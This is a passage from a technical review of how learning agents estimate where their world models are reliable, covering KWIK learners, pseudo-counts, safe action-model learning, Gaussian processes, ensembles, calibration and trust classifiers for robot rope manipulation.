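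A KWIK learner checks which costs the data determine. The bottom path includes an edge with features (0, 1, 1), which is the difference between the features of the two edges already seen. That edge must therefore cost 2 whatever the weights are, and the bottom path costs 14 in total. The top path has edges with features (0, 0, 1), which no combination of the observed edges' features can produce. The learner outputs "I don't know" for these edges, so the agent tries the top path and finds that they cost 0. The top path costs 12 in total, the lowest of any path.

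Li and colleagues give bounds for several kinds of model. Those marked "about" leave out constants, and in the fourth row logarithms as well.

| What the learner predicts | Limit on "I don't know" answers |
|---|---|
| Any noise-free function of finitely many inputs | One per input |
| One of $h$ candidate functions, without noise | $h - 1$ |
| A linear function of $d$ features, without noise | $d$ |
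| The same, with noise | About $d^3/\varepsilon^4$ |
| The probability of a yes-or-no outcome | $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| All transition probabilities for $N$ states and $k$ actions | About $(N^2k/\varepsilon^2)\ln(Nk/\delta)$ |

An agent can also combine learners for separate parts of a problem. The combined learner outputs "I don't know" whenever any of them does, and the bound on how often this happens is roughly the sum of their individual bounds. If each feature of the next state depends on only a few features of the current one, the agent can learn each dependence separately.

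Some simple rules are hard for a KWIK learner. Suppose there are $n$ features, and an action works only when particular ones are all present. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can guess "no" whenever it is unsure and will be wrong at most $n+1$ times. A KWIK learner may have to answer "I don't know" on the order of $2^{n/2}$ times, because it can't answer "no" until it has seen enough failures to be certain.

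The definition also assumes realizability, meaning that the true function is among the candidates. Suppose a learner can represent the door only as always open or always shut. The first time it sees the door open, it rules out "always shut" and never answers "I don't know" again, even though its prediction is wrong seven times in ten. Li and colleagues left the unrealizable case as an open problem.

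### Why plain counts fail in large worlds

Suppose a state consists of ten binary features and the agent has four actions, each of which either succeeds or fails. There are $2^{10} \times 4 = 4{,}096$ state-action pairs, and at 185 trials each the agent needs 757,760 trials. At one trial per second, that takes nearly nine days. With twenty features, the agent needs 776 million trials, which take about 25 years.

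Even this is optimistic, because the 95% confidence applies to each estimate separately, so on average up to 205 of the 4,096 estimates could be off by more than 0.1. To be 95% confident that all of them are within 0.1, the agent needs 601 trials per pair, or about 2.5 million in total.

The agent needs so many trials because a trial of one pair adds nothing to the estimate for any other. If success depends on only two of the ten features, and the agent knows which two, it has 16 cases to distinguish and needs 2,960 trials. The problem is worse with camera images, because the agent may never see exactly the same image twice, and then every count stays at 0 or 1.

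### Counting similar states together

One remedy is to divide the states into regions and count visits to each region. The counts then don't distinguish between states in the same region. For example, if a region includes states with a door open and states with it shut, visits to either kind raise the count for both. Finer regions bring back the original problem. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a grid over many dimensions needs an extremely large number of cells, and that its boundaries often separate neighboring data. The agent can also hash each state to a short binary code and count the codes, but these counts are only as accurate as the hash function.

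An agent can avoid fixed boundaries by counting the recorded states within some radius of the current one. *SUN* (2026), an exploration method, does this to find goals that are new to the agent. The right radius depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Shrinking it from 0.5 to 0.1 leaves 4% of the volume in two dimensions but less than 0.0003% in eight. In tests with two- or three-dimensional goals, any radius from 0.1 up worked about equally well. For a lunar-landing task with eight-dimensional goals, only 0.5 was adequate, because a small radius left almost every state with a count of one.

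A third approach derives a count from a density model, which assigns each state a probability based on the states seen so far. Bellemare and colleagues introduced it in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016). Let $\rho$ be the probability of a state before the model trains on it once more, and $\rho'$ the probability afterward. If these came from real counts, with $N$ visits among $n$ observations, they would be $N/n$ and $(N+1)/(n+1)$. Solving for $N$ gives the pseudo-count:

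$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

For a state seen 3 times in 10 observations, $\rho = 0.3$ and $\rho' = 4/11$, and the formula returns 3. The formula also gives counts for states the agent has never visited. If one training step raises the probability of a new image from 0.020 to 0.021, its pseudo-count is about 20, because the density model was trained on many similar images. This is helpful if the new state behaves like the familiar ones. But a locked door may look just like an unlocked one, which would give it a pseudo-count of 20 even if the agent has never encountered a locked door.

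Pseudo-counts also require a density model with certain properties. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) lists two: the probability of a state must not fall when the model trains on it, and the model must learn more slowly over time. Otherwise $\rho' - \rho$ would not shrink, and the pseudo-count would stop growing however often the agent returned to that state.

Because density models take a lot of computation to keep up to date, *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026), a paper on search in language-model reasoning, instead uses a coin-flipping network, a method from 2023. Each time a state occurs, the program draws a new list of random labels, each +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict them from the state. The network's best prediction is the average of the labels it has seen for that state. The square of this average is 1 after one visit and $1/n$ on average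 after $n$ visits, so the program can estimate the count from the size of the output. This relationship holds exactly only for an ideal network. A real network also gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so the problem of the look-alike doors remains.

Researchers developed most of these methods to guide exploration, where a wrong count wastes some trials. The risk is greater when a planner uses the count to decide what to trust, because a count that is too high makes a bad prediction look safe. Even an exact count measures only the amount of data, so it stays high when the world changes or when the model is too small to fit the data.

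### Allowing only what has always worked

In symbolic planning, a state is a list of variables with values, such as "door: open". Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the values the action sets. In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) consider an agent whose actions must never fail, such as a tiny medical robot inside a patient. The agent can't experiment, so it has to learn from recordings of plans that succeeded.

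Their rule is to treat everything that held in all the recorded uses of an action as a precondition. Suppose the delivery robot is standing at the door, where it can see whether the door is open, and has two recordings of going through:

| | Door | Lights | Parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First success | Open | On | Yes |
| Second success | Open | On | No |
| Learned precondition | Open | On | Either |

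The only real precondition is that the door is open. A real precondition holds in every success, so the learned list must include it, and the action will work whenever the list allows it. But the list may also include conditions that just happened to hold in every recorded success, such as the lights being on. In that case, the planner will find no way through the door at night, even if the door is open, until someone supplies a recording of a success in the dark.

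The learned model includes only the effects that appear as changes in the recordings. It misses an effect if the variable already had the resulting value in every recording of the action. This does no harm, because the model then lists that value as a precondition, so the planner uses the action only when the variable already has it. Every plan found with the learned model therefore works in the real world, provided that outcomes are deterministic and the state includes everything that matters, such as whether the door is locked.

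A precondition is a list of features that must all be present, and KWIK learners handle such rules badly. Stern and Juba's method treats "I don't know" as "no", so all its errors are needless refusals. They prove that these refusals become rare if future tasks resemble the recorded ones. For ten binary variables and four actions, 961 recorded plans are enough to solve at least 90% of such tasks, with 95% confidence. For twenty variables, the number rises to 1,516, whereas the number of trials needed for plain counts grew a thousandfold. The comparison somewhat favors the symbolic method, since its world has no randomness and each recording may contain many actions.

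Later work relaxes these restrictions. The method in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) lets a recording about one door count for all doors, and recovered the true model in twelve benchmark domains from at most two recordings each. Deng and Juba allow random outcomes in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (2026), as long as each action has only a few possible sets of effects. When several agents act at once, it may be unclear whose action caused a change. Mordoch, Karat and colleagues prove in *Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations* (2026) that the data needed for a safe model can then grow exponentially with the number of agents.

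For numeric variables such as battery charge, the safe region is everything between the recorded successes. If a robot has climbed a ramp at 40% and at 90% charge, the safe region includes 60% but not 35%. In *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning*, Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026) prove that recorded failures can never enlarge this region when the preconditions are linear inequalities, because the true limit might lie just beyond the last success. Failures do help refine a second, optimistic model, which permits whatever the data have not ruled out. Their program, NOAM, uses the optimistic model only if it finds no plan in the safe one, and explores if both fail. In nine benchmark domains, it could solve most test problems after fewer than 100 episodes.

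Two such models, one cautious and one permissive, also serve as a record of reliability. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) proves that both converge on the true model given enough examples, so the agent has yet to learn about any action that only the permissive model allows. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a larger set of candidate models and chooses the actions on which they differ most. The method tolerates noisy observations and worked in two tasks on a real robot arm, but the agent has to try actions whose results it can't yet predict.

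## Can a model report its own uncertainty?

Counting works only with a rule for which states are similar enough to share data. A learned model already contains such a rule, because it predicts outcomes in new states from what happened in others. Several kinds of model can use this rule to estimate the error of each prediction, whether the states are camera images or entries in a small table. But the prediction and the error estimate come from the same model, so one bad assumption can make both wrong.

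### Averaging over every function that fits

PILCO, a method from 2011, learned to swing up a pole on a moving cart with very little data. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) describes the problem it addressed as model bias, in which an agent picks one of the many models that fit its data and plans as if that model were certainly right. The less data the agent has, the more models fit. PILCO instead averages over all of them.

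A Gaussian process makes this average computable. It starts from a probability distribution over functions and shifts probability toward those that fit the data. A covariance function $k$ sets how closely the outputs at two inputs should resemble each other. For a single input, the version in *PIPPS* (2019), a later method based on PILCO, is

$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\!\big(-(x-x')^2/\ell\big)$$

where $s^2$ is the variance before any data and $\ell$ sets how far the resemblance extends. After one observation at $x_1$, the variance of the function's value at $x$ is

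$$\sigma_f^2(x) = s^2 - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{s^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

Here $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance, which the method also learns. With $s^2 = \ell = 1$ and $\sigma_n^2 = 0.1$, the variance $\sigma_f^2$ is 0.09 at the observed point, 0.45 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.88 at a distance of 1. At a distance of 2 it is almost exactly 1, its value with no data. The variance of the next measurement is $\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_n^2$, where $\sigma_f^2$ is epistemic and shrinks as data accumulate nearby, but $\sigma_n^2$ is aleatoric and remains.

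*Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015), the fuller account of PILCO, contrasts this with a deterministic model, which outputs a single prediction as if it were certain, even where it has no data. PILCO also carries uncertainty forward along each simulated trajectory, so later predictions include the uncertainty about the state they start from.

The method scales poorly because its computing time grows with the cube of the amount of data. For this reason, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, could run their Gaussian-process baseline only on the simplest of four tasks. They add that the usual covariance functions assume smooth changes, but a robot's motion changes abruptly when a foot hits the floor. The variance also depends on distance between inputs, so a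 locked door that looks like an unlocked one gets a low variance here too.

### Networks that output a variance

A neural network can output two numbers for each quantity it predicts, a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. Apart from a constant, the negative log-likelihood for a true value $y$ is then

$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

A larger $\sigma^2$ reduces the first term and increases the second. If the squared errors in some region average $E$, the loss there is lowest at $\sigma^2 = E$, so the network learns to predict its own average squared error. After 1,000 trips through the shortcut, it would ideally output the correct mean of 3.0 and the correct variance of 21.

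After two trips that both earned 10, the best fit has a mean of 10 and a variance of 0. The learned variance measures how scattered the data are and doesn't account for there being only two trips. Where there are no data, the loss does not constrain the variance, and Chua and colleagues found that it occasionally collapsed to zero or grew toward infinity there. They limited it to the range it takes on the training data, which they report helped significantly. The limit rules out extreme values, but the variance can still be wrong.

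A programming choice can also make a model's reported uncertainty unreliable. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined the released code of RWM-U, a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. The code drew a sample from the predicted distribution, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and penalized the sample's squared error against the observed value $y$. On average, this penalty equals $(\mu-y)^2 + \sigma^2$, which is lowest at $\sigma = 0$ however noisy the data are. On synthetic data with known noise, the network's $\sigma$ was 22 times too small, whereas training with the likelihood loss recovered the noise level almost exactly. RWM-U's developers had interpreted its low variance as a sign that the environment had little randomness.

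### Why several networks disagree where data are thin

Chua and colleagues' method, PETS, trains five such networks. Each starts from different random parameters and trains on its own sample of $N$ transitions, drawn with replacement from the $N$ recorded ones. Where data are plentiful, all five fit the same pattern and make nearly the same predictions. Elsewhere, training doesn't make them agree, so each prediction depends on the network's starting parameters and the transitions in its sample. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still relies on this idea to find where its simulated trajectories are accurate enough to use.

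If member $m$ of an ensemble of $M$ predicts mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, the total variance is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2$$

The first term is the average of the members' variances, and researchers usually call it aleatoric. The second term, the variance of the members' means, is the epistemic part. Its square root is a common measure of ensemble disagreement.

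Suppose the delivery robot has a five-member ensemble that predicts these returns:

| Route | Members' predictions | Mean | Variance of the means | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 14, 12, 10, 8, 6 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.83 |
| Corridor | 8.1, 8.0, 8.0, 8.0, 7.9 | 8.0 | 0.004 | 0.06 |

If every member also outputs a variance of 0.25 for both routes, the total variance is 8.25 for the shortcut, 97% of it epistemic, and 0.254 for the corridor, less than 2% of it epistemic. The shortcut still has the higher mean, but the robot can now use the epistemic variance to identify that mean as doubtful.

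Resampling alone would not have produced this spread. Both recorded shortcut trips earned 10, so any training set that includes either of them shows a return of 10 for the shortcut, and only about one set in seven leaves both out. The rest of the disagreement must come from the random starting parameters, which also explain why two members predict returns above 10, the highest the shortcut can give. The true return of 3.0 is lower than all five predictions and below their mean by 2.5 times the disagreement. The ensemble correctly ranks the shortcut as the less certain route but underestimates the error in its prediction.

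To plan, PETS simulates each candidate action sequence with 20 particles, which are parallel copies of the current state. In one version, each particle is assigned one ensemble member and keeps it for the whole simulation. The spread among particles that share a member then reflects aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread between the members' averages reflects epistemic uncertainty. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PETS needed about one-eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic, a leading model-free method.

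Chua and colleagues then removed parts of the method. Ensembles of networks that predict variance did best on every task except the simplest. Models with only ensembling or only variance prediction came next, and a single network that predicted no variance came last. The planner's method of carrying uncertainty along the trajectory made little difference. Much of the benefit may therefore come from models that fit scarce data better, rather than from how the planner uses the uncertainty.

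### When all the members are wrong together

Disagreement reveals a lack of data, but a model can also be wrong because it is too small for its task. If all five of the robot's members can represent the door only as always open or always shut, then with enough data they all predict a return of 0. They don't disagree, though the true return is 3.0. Members that also learn a variance will do better, because the variance includes the model's error. The average squared error around a prediction of 0 is $0.3 \times 10^2 = 30$, so they learn a variance of 30, which is the door's real variance of 21 plus the square of the model's error, $3^2 = 9$.

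Abbas and colleagues tested this idea. They argue that a model too simple to capture a pattern can treat the part it misses as noise. For example, the curve $x + \sin x$ is a straight line plus a disturbance that depends on $x$. Ensemble members that all lack the capacity to fit the sine wave tend to converge on the same line, because it is the best fit available to each.

In their first experiment, they fitted networks of three sizes to 5,000 noise-free points from $y = x + \sin 4x + \sin 13x$. With the largest network, the ensemble members fitted the curve and disagreed outside the range of the data, as they should. The two smaller networks could not fit the whole curve. The learned variance was high where they erred, but four methods for measuring uncertainty about the parameters missed many of these errors. The four methods were a plain ensemble, two variants that add fixed random functions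 to the members, and dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and compares the outputs.

The second experiment used the Acrobot task, where small models had earlier wrecked the agent's learning. The agent gave less weight to simulated trajectories with high uncertainty. When it measured uncertainty by the learned variance, it learned faster than the same learner without a model, even though its model had only four hidden units. With disagreement as the measure, it did about as well early on, but its performance later collapsed. Abbas and colleagues presume that the ensemble members had converged on similar wrong predictions. Changing the loss function without using the variance to weight trajectories did not prevent the failure.

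They also measured how well each signal correlated with the model's true squared error, using 20 networks of the smallest size. As training went on, disagreement correlated less with the error and the learned variance correlated more. Their sum, the total variance above, correlated best throughout. Acrobot is deterministic, so all the learned variance reflected the model's limits. Calling that term aleatoric is therefore misleading for a small model, where it includes errors that a larger model would remove.

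### Checking the probabilities against what happens

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. When a calibrated model gives an 80% chance to each of many events, about 80% of them happen. For a continuous quantity, the outcome should fall below the model's predicted 90th percentile 90% of the time, and likewise for every other percentile. If the model predicts a normal distribution, about 68% of outcomes should fall within one standard deviation of the predicted mean and about 95% within two.

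*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) describes how to test calibration on data the model has not trained on. For each of several levels $p_j$ (10%, 20% and so on), one computes the fraction $\hat{p}_j$ of outcomes that fall below the model's predicted percentile for that level. Plotting $\hat{p}_j$ against $p_j$ gives a reliability curve, which is a straight diagonal for a calibrated model. The calibration loss, $\sum_j (\hat{p}_j - p_j)^2$, summarizes the plot in one number.

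One way to correct a model's reported uncertainty is to fit a second function that maps each predicted percentile to the percentage of observed outcomes that fall below it. If only 75% of outcomes fall below the predicted 90th percentile, the function relabels it as the 75th. The original model doesn't change, but fitting the correction requires setting aside some recorded transitions.

Malik and colleagues tested this correction on stock orders for the 100 best-selling products of an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. With an uncorrected demand model, the planner ordered too little, leaving 5.4% of demand unmet while 1.0% of stock spoiled. Correcting the model reduced unmet demand to 2.8% and raised spoilage to 2.2%, and the total of spoiled and missing units fell by 18%. On the half-cheetah, a corrected version of PETS reached top performance with half the data. Malik and colleagues acknowledge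 that an uncalibrated model can still plan well if it ranks the actions correctly.

Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. Suppose a door is open three days in ten, on a fixed schedule. A model that predicts a 30% chance that it's open every day is perfectly calibrated. A model that has learned the schedule is also calibrated, but it is far more helpful because it predicts with confidence whether the door will be open on a given day. Statisticians call this quality sharpness.

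Calibration is also an average over the states and actions on which it was measured. The robot's 90% intervals could miss on every shortcut trip and still be right 90% of the time overall, because 998 of its 1,000 trips used the corridor. That record doesn't show how reliable the intervals will be once the planner switches to the shortcut.

*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) measured this effect for conformal prediction, which builds intervals from past errors. The simplest version takes the model's errors on held-out transitions, finds the value that 90% of them stay below, and uses that value as the margin for new predictions. For any model, new errors then stay within the margin at least 90% of the time on average, provided that the new transitions come from the same source as the held-out ones. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns against treating such intervals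 as interchangeable with a predicted distribution or with epistemic uncertainty.

Mittal and Gupta tested a released video-feature model on 192 recorded transitions of a real robot arm. They drew calibration data mostly from small movements and test data mostly from large ones, where the model makes bigger errors. The model stayed the same, but the 90% intervals contained the true value 81.6% of the time under a mild shift between calibration and test data, 69.0% under a stronger one and 55.0% under the strongest.

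Their remedy is to weight each calibration transition by how much more often it occurs under the new policy than under the old one. A classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones can estimate these weights without data on new outcomes. Under the strongest shift, weighting raised coverage to 90.9%, but the 500 weighted calibration transitions carried only as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. The test conditions favored the method, since both sets came from the same 192 transitions and the shift exactly matched the classifier's functional form.

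If the robot switches entirely to the shortcut, the two shortcut trips go from 0.2% of trips to 100%, so each gets a weight of 500 and the corridor trips get 0. The method gives the coming trip a weight of 500 too and treats its error as infinite. That is a third of the total weight, more than the 10% that the interval may leave out, so the interval has no upper limit. An unlimited interval is reasonable with only two trips to go on, but the method can't compute weights at all for an action that the robot has never tried.

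### Good at ranking errors, poor at sizing them

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared uncertainty measures with the true prediction error on half-cheetah and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One test used data collected by different policies from those that produced the training data. For a harder test, they trained policies inside the model without any safeguard and picked those whose return the model overestimated most. They then replayed the model's steps in the real simulator to find the true errors.

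The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if a measure puts the errors in exactly the right order and 0 if it has no relation to them.

| Measure | Other policies' data: half-cheetah | Other policies' data: Hopper | Exploited model: half-cheetah | Exploited model: Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of total variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Largest gap between two members' means | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
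| Largest variance output by any member | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Spread of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The simplest statistic did best, and the two that rely on details of the predicted distributions did badly. On half-cheetah, every useful measure got worse at ranking errors once a policy had exploited the model, which is when reliable uncertainty estimates matter most for planning. Enlarging the ensemble helped in some settings and hurt in others.

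Singh's study of RWM-U found that the model's uncertainty estimates ranked its errors well but understated their size. Over 100 simulated steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true error. But only 4.6% of true values fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the 68% expected from a calibrated normal distribution. Even for predictions one step ahead, the figure was only 16%.

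RWM-U's design is part of the cause. Its five members share 89% of their parameters, so they can differ only in how they use a common internal state. The software also feeds the average prediction back to all five at each step, so their differences never accumulate. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Five fully separate networks also came closer to the right scale than five with shared parameters, but having 3.5 times as many parameters in total may explain some of the gain.

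Rescaling the disagreement is difficult because the correction depends on how far ahead the model predicts. The disagreement had to be multiplied by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps. Using a separate factor for each horizon brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to 68%, but at 100 steps only 84% of errors were within two standard deviations, instead of the expected 95%. The correction often missed the target coverage on recordings that Singh's own models had not trained on. These results come from 200 seconds of data from one robot with one gait.

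If a planner only compares the risk of two predictions, uncertainty estimates that rank them well may be enough. The size of the estimates also has to be accurate if the planner subtracts them from predicted returns.

### Confident errors far from the data

An ensemble can flag an unfamiliar state only if its members' predictions differ there, which isn't guaranteed. Lu and colleagues found that the best uncertainty measures were good at identifying steps with large errors but less good at identifying steps far from the training data. Some of this is desirable, because a model can be accurate far from its training data. They also point to feature collapse, a known fault of neural networks in which the inner layers give very different inputs nearly the same representation. Every member then gives an unfamiliar state the same prediction as a familiar one.

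In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a further problem with the kind of model Dreamer agents use, which compresses each image into a latent state and predicts the next one from it. They trained agents on four simulated control tasks, along with a five-member ensemble to measure uncertainty. They then used the world model to predict 50 steps from familiar and unfamiliar starting states, replayed the same actions in the physics simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the simulator's.

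Position errors accumulated from both kinds of start. From familiar states, disagreement stayed low even as the errors grew. From unfamiliar ones, it began high but soon fell to the same low level. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the model pulls simulated states back toward regions with plenty of training data. For example, the delivery robot might enter an unknown wing of the building, and all five members might predict that it will be back in the usual corridor two steps later. Disagreement would then be low even though the prediction is wrong. The models also overestimated rewards, probably because the data in the well-known regions came from an agent that was already performing well.

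Some of the fall in disagreement may be a selection effect. Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar states for their high disagreement, and extreme values tend to be less extreme at the next measurement. Selection can't explain the results from familiar starting states, where errors grew while disagreement stayed low. The evidence for the attractor is weaker because it comes from two-dimensional plots of a few trajectories.

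Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that disagreement ranked errors well near the training data and worse farther away, then tested a score that combined disagreement with distance from the training data. With its settings fixed in advance, the combined score ranked errors less well on new groups of test cases than it had before, while disagreement alone remained informative.

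A Gaussian process becomes uncertain far from its data by design, but it is impractical for large problems. The other remedies with experimental support (limiting the variance, using separate ensemble members, and adding a learned variance to the ensemble's disagreement) improve the uncertainty estimate but don't guarantee a warning in regions unlike the training data. Rescaling and reweighting can't guarantee one either, because both need real outcomes from those regions.

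## Can an agent learn from its mistakes where its model fails?

Whenever a robot acts, it finds out how good its prediction was. It can store the state and action, the predicted next state $\hat{s}'$, the real next state $s'$ and the distance $d(s', \hat{s}')$ between the last two. A second predictor can then learn to estimate that distance, or just whether it will be small, without changing the transition model. This works for any kind of model, including physics simulators and hand-written formulas that give no uncertainty estimate. It can also catch an error that all ensemble members share, because the second predictor learns from real outcomes rather than from disagreement between members.

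Learning that a prediction will fail is often easier than using the same data to repair the model, which requires learning what will happen instead. When a rope catches on a hook, its motion depends on friction and stiffness that are hard to measure. A planner doesn't need these values if it can go around the hook.

### Ropes and hooks

*Learning When to Trust a Dynamics Model for Planning* (McConachie, Power and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that holds a rope between two grippers and has to carry it past hooks and through narrow slits. Simulating the rope is too slow for a planner that checks thousands of motions, so the planner uses a virtual elastic band, the shortest path through the rope between the grippers. This model leaves out the rope's slack, which can catch on a hook and stop the robot.

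They ran 4,190 plans in a physics simulator, all in one scene with a hook and with the same length of rope. This gave 562,177 transitions. They labeled a transition reliable if the predicted band was close to the real one both before and after the motion, and unreliable otherwise. They then trained a neural network to predict the label from a 3D grid showing the obstacles and the band's two predicted positions. It was right on 91% of held-out transitions.

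The planner was a rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), which grows a tree of states from the starting point. It repeatedly picks a state in the tree, tries a motion from it, and adds the predicted next state if the motion passes checks such as avoiding collisions. The search ends when a branch reaches the goal. The classifier is another check, so the tree rarely includes transitions it labels unreliable.

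The planner still accepts a transition the classifier rejects with probability $e^{-kp}$, where $p$ is the classifier's held-out accuracy and $k$ is a constant. With $k = 10$ and $p = 0.91$, it accepts about one in 9,000 of these transitions. This exception allows for classifier mistakes. When McConachie and colleagues removed it, the classifier sometimes rejected every motion from the starting state.

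The table gives the number of plans, out of 30, that worked when the simulated robot carried them out.

| Scene | No classifier | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Training scene, 0.87 m rope | 20 | 29 |
| Same scene, 0.55 m rope | 18 | 30 |
| Same scene, 1.13 m rope | 23 | 29 |
| Same scene, 1.59 m rope | 18 | 27 |
| Several hooks and two slits | 9 | 13 |
| Small hook at a narrow slit | 0 | 20 |
| Car engine with two hooks | 1 | 10 |

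The classifier helped everywhere, even with ropes and obstacles it had not trained on, but most plans still failed in the scene with several hooks and around the engine. Planning time also rose, from 3.7 to 17.3 seconds in the training scene.

The labels caused part of the trouble. Once a prediction had gone wrong, every later transition in that plan was labeled unreliable, even if the model would have predicted it well from the right starting point. The classifier learned that contact with objects is usually unreliable, so the planner avoided contact, which some tasks require. The classifier also receives only the band, so it can't distinguish two ropes that have the same band but different slack, even when only one of them would snag.

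Held-out accuracy was a poor way to choose a classifier, because less accurate ones sometimes produced equally good or better plans. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) reports that total prediction error can be misleading in a similar way, because it doesn't distinguish the few errors that cause failures from the rest.

### A learned model and a way to get unstuck

Mitrano, McConachie and Berenson replaced the elastic band with a learned model in *Learning where to trust unreliable models in an unstructured world* (2021). Mitrano (2024) gives the fullest account in a chapter of *Data-Efficient Robotic Manipulation of Deformable One-dimensional Objects with Unreliable Dynamics*.

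They collected data in two phases. First, a simulated robot moved a rope at random in free space, with no obstacles, and an ensemble of networks learned to predict how the rope moves. Then they added obstacles, let the robot move at random again, and compared the ensemble's average prediction with what happened. A prediction counted as accurate if its error was below the 90th percentile of the model's errors in free space. They discarded the transitions that followed a first failure instead of labeling them unreliable. The two phases totaled 163,840 transitions for one task and 140,400 for the other.

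They also dealt with a robot that is already somewhere its model can't be trusted. If the classifier rejects all 32 randomly sampled actions, they consider the robot stuck. Another network, trained on the second phase's data, picks the action most likely to lead to a state where the classifier accepts some actions again.

In one task, a gripper drags a rope by one end until the other end reaches a target. In the other, two arms hold the rope's ends and place its midpoint. A trial succeeded if the rope ended within 5 cm of the target. The dragging task had 50 trials and the two-arm task had 100, all in simulation.

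| Method | Dragging | Two arms |
|---|---|---|
| One model of all motion, including contact | 32% | 17.7% |
| Free-space model alone | 60% | 47% |
| Free-space model and classifier | 76% | 61% |
| The same, with random recovery actions | Not needed | 78% |
| The same, with learned recovery actions | Not needed | 84% |

The model of all motion was trained on as much data as the free-space model and classifier combined, so the comparison supports learning where a simple model fails rather than learning a complete model. But the comparison included only one network design for the complete model, and Mitrano acknowledges that other designs may predict contact better. In the dragging task, a hand-written rule that rejected any prediction of the rope entering an obstacle did as well as the classifier, with 78% success. Learned recovery was only slightly more successful than random recovery, but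 it needed 177 recovery actions instead of 613.

Adding the ensemble's disagreement to the classifier's inputs brought no significant improvement. This makes sense because the ensemble's members did not receive the obstacles as input, so their disagreement couldn't reveal that a hook was in the way.

The method can't reach goals that require motions the free-space model predicts badly. For example, it can drag a charging cable into place, but plugging in the phone takes a different method, as the University of Michigan's *Helping robots learn what they can and can't do in new situations* points out. The recovery network tended to raise the grippers, which frees a rope lying on a table but snags one under a ledge. In the physical robot demonstrations, the researchers planned in a simulator, and the robots carried out the plans without sensing the rope.

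Mitrano also considers the datasets too large to collect on a real robot. In a later chapter, Mitrano reduces the need for data by making altered copies of each recorded transition, for example by moving the rope and grippers together to another spot while preserving any contact. With these copies, a real two-armed robot learned a classifier from several hours of data.

### Raising the cost of a surprise

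CMAX needs no dataset before it starts. Vemula, Oza and colleagues (2020), in *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees*, designed it for robots whose models are too complex to repair during a task. The robot keeps a list $\mathcal{X}$ of the state-action pairs that its model got wrong, which is empty at first. It then repeats these steps until it reaches the goal:

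1. Search a limited number of states ahead with the model, and find the path with the lowest estimated total cost.
2. Carry out the first action on that path.
3. Compare the real next state with the predicted one.
4. If they differ, add the state and action to $\mathcal{X}$.

The planner never changes the model's predictions, only the costs:

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = \begin{cases} |S| & \text{if } (s,a) \in \mathcal{X} \\ c(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

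Here $|S|$ is the number of states. An ordinary step costs at most 1, so any path that visits no state twice and avoids the listed pairs costs less than a single listed pair. The planner will therefore take even a very long detour rather than repeat a known mistake.

In a large state space, recording state-action pairs one at a time would take too many failures, so CMAX draws a sphere around each state where an action failed and penalizes that action everywhere inside it. It ignores small errors that the robot's controller can correct. If the spheres are too large, CMAX also penalizes actions that the model predicts correctly, and if they are too small, the robot must fail many times before they cover a region where the model is wrong.

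CMAX is guaranteed to get the robot to the goal under certain assumptions. Outcomes must be deterministic, and the initial estimates of the remaining cost must never be too high. Most importantly, there must always be a path from the robot's current state to the goal that uses no pair on the list. (With spheres, the path must also stay outside them.) The robot then needs at most $|S|^2$ steps. If it can search the whole state space each time it plans, the limit is $|S|(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of pairs the model gets wrong. This second limit holds because the robot takes at most $|S|$ steps before it reaches the goal or finds another wrong pair, and it can find at most $n$ of them. With 100 states and five wrong pairs, the limit is 600 steps.

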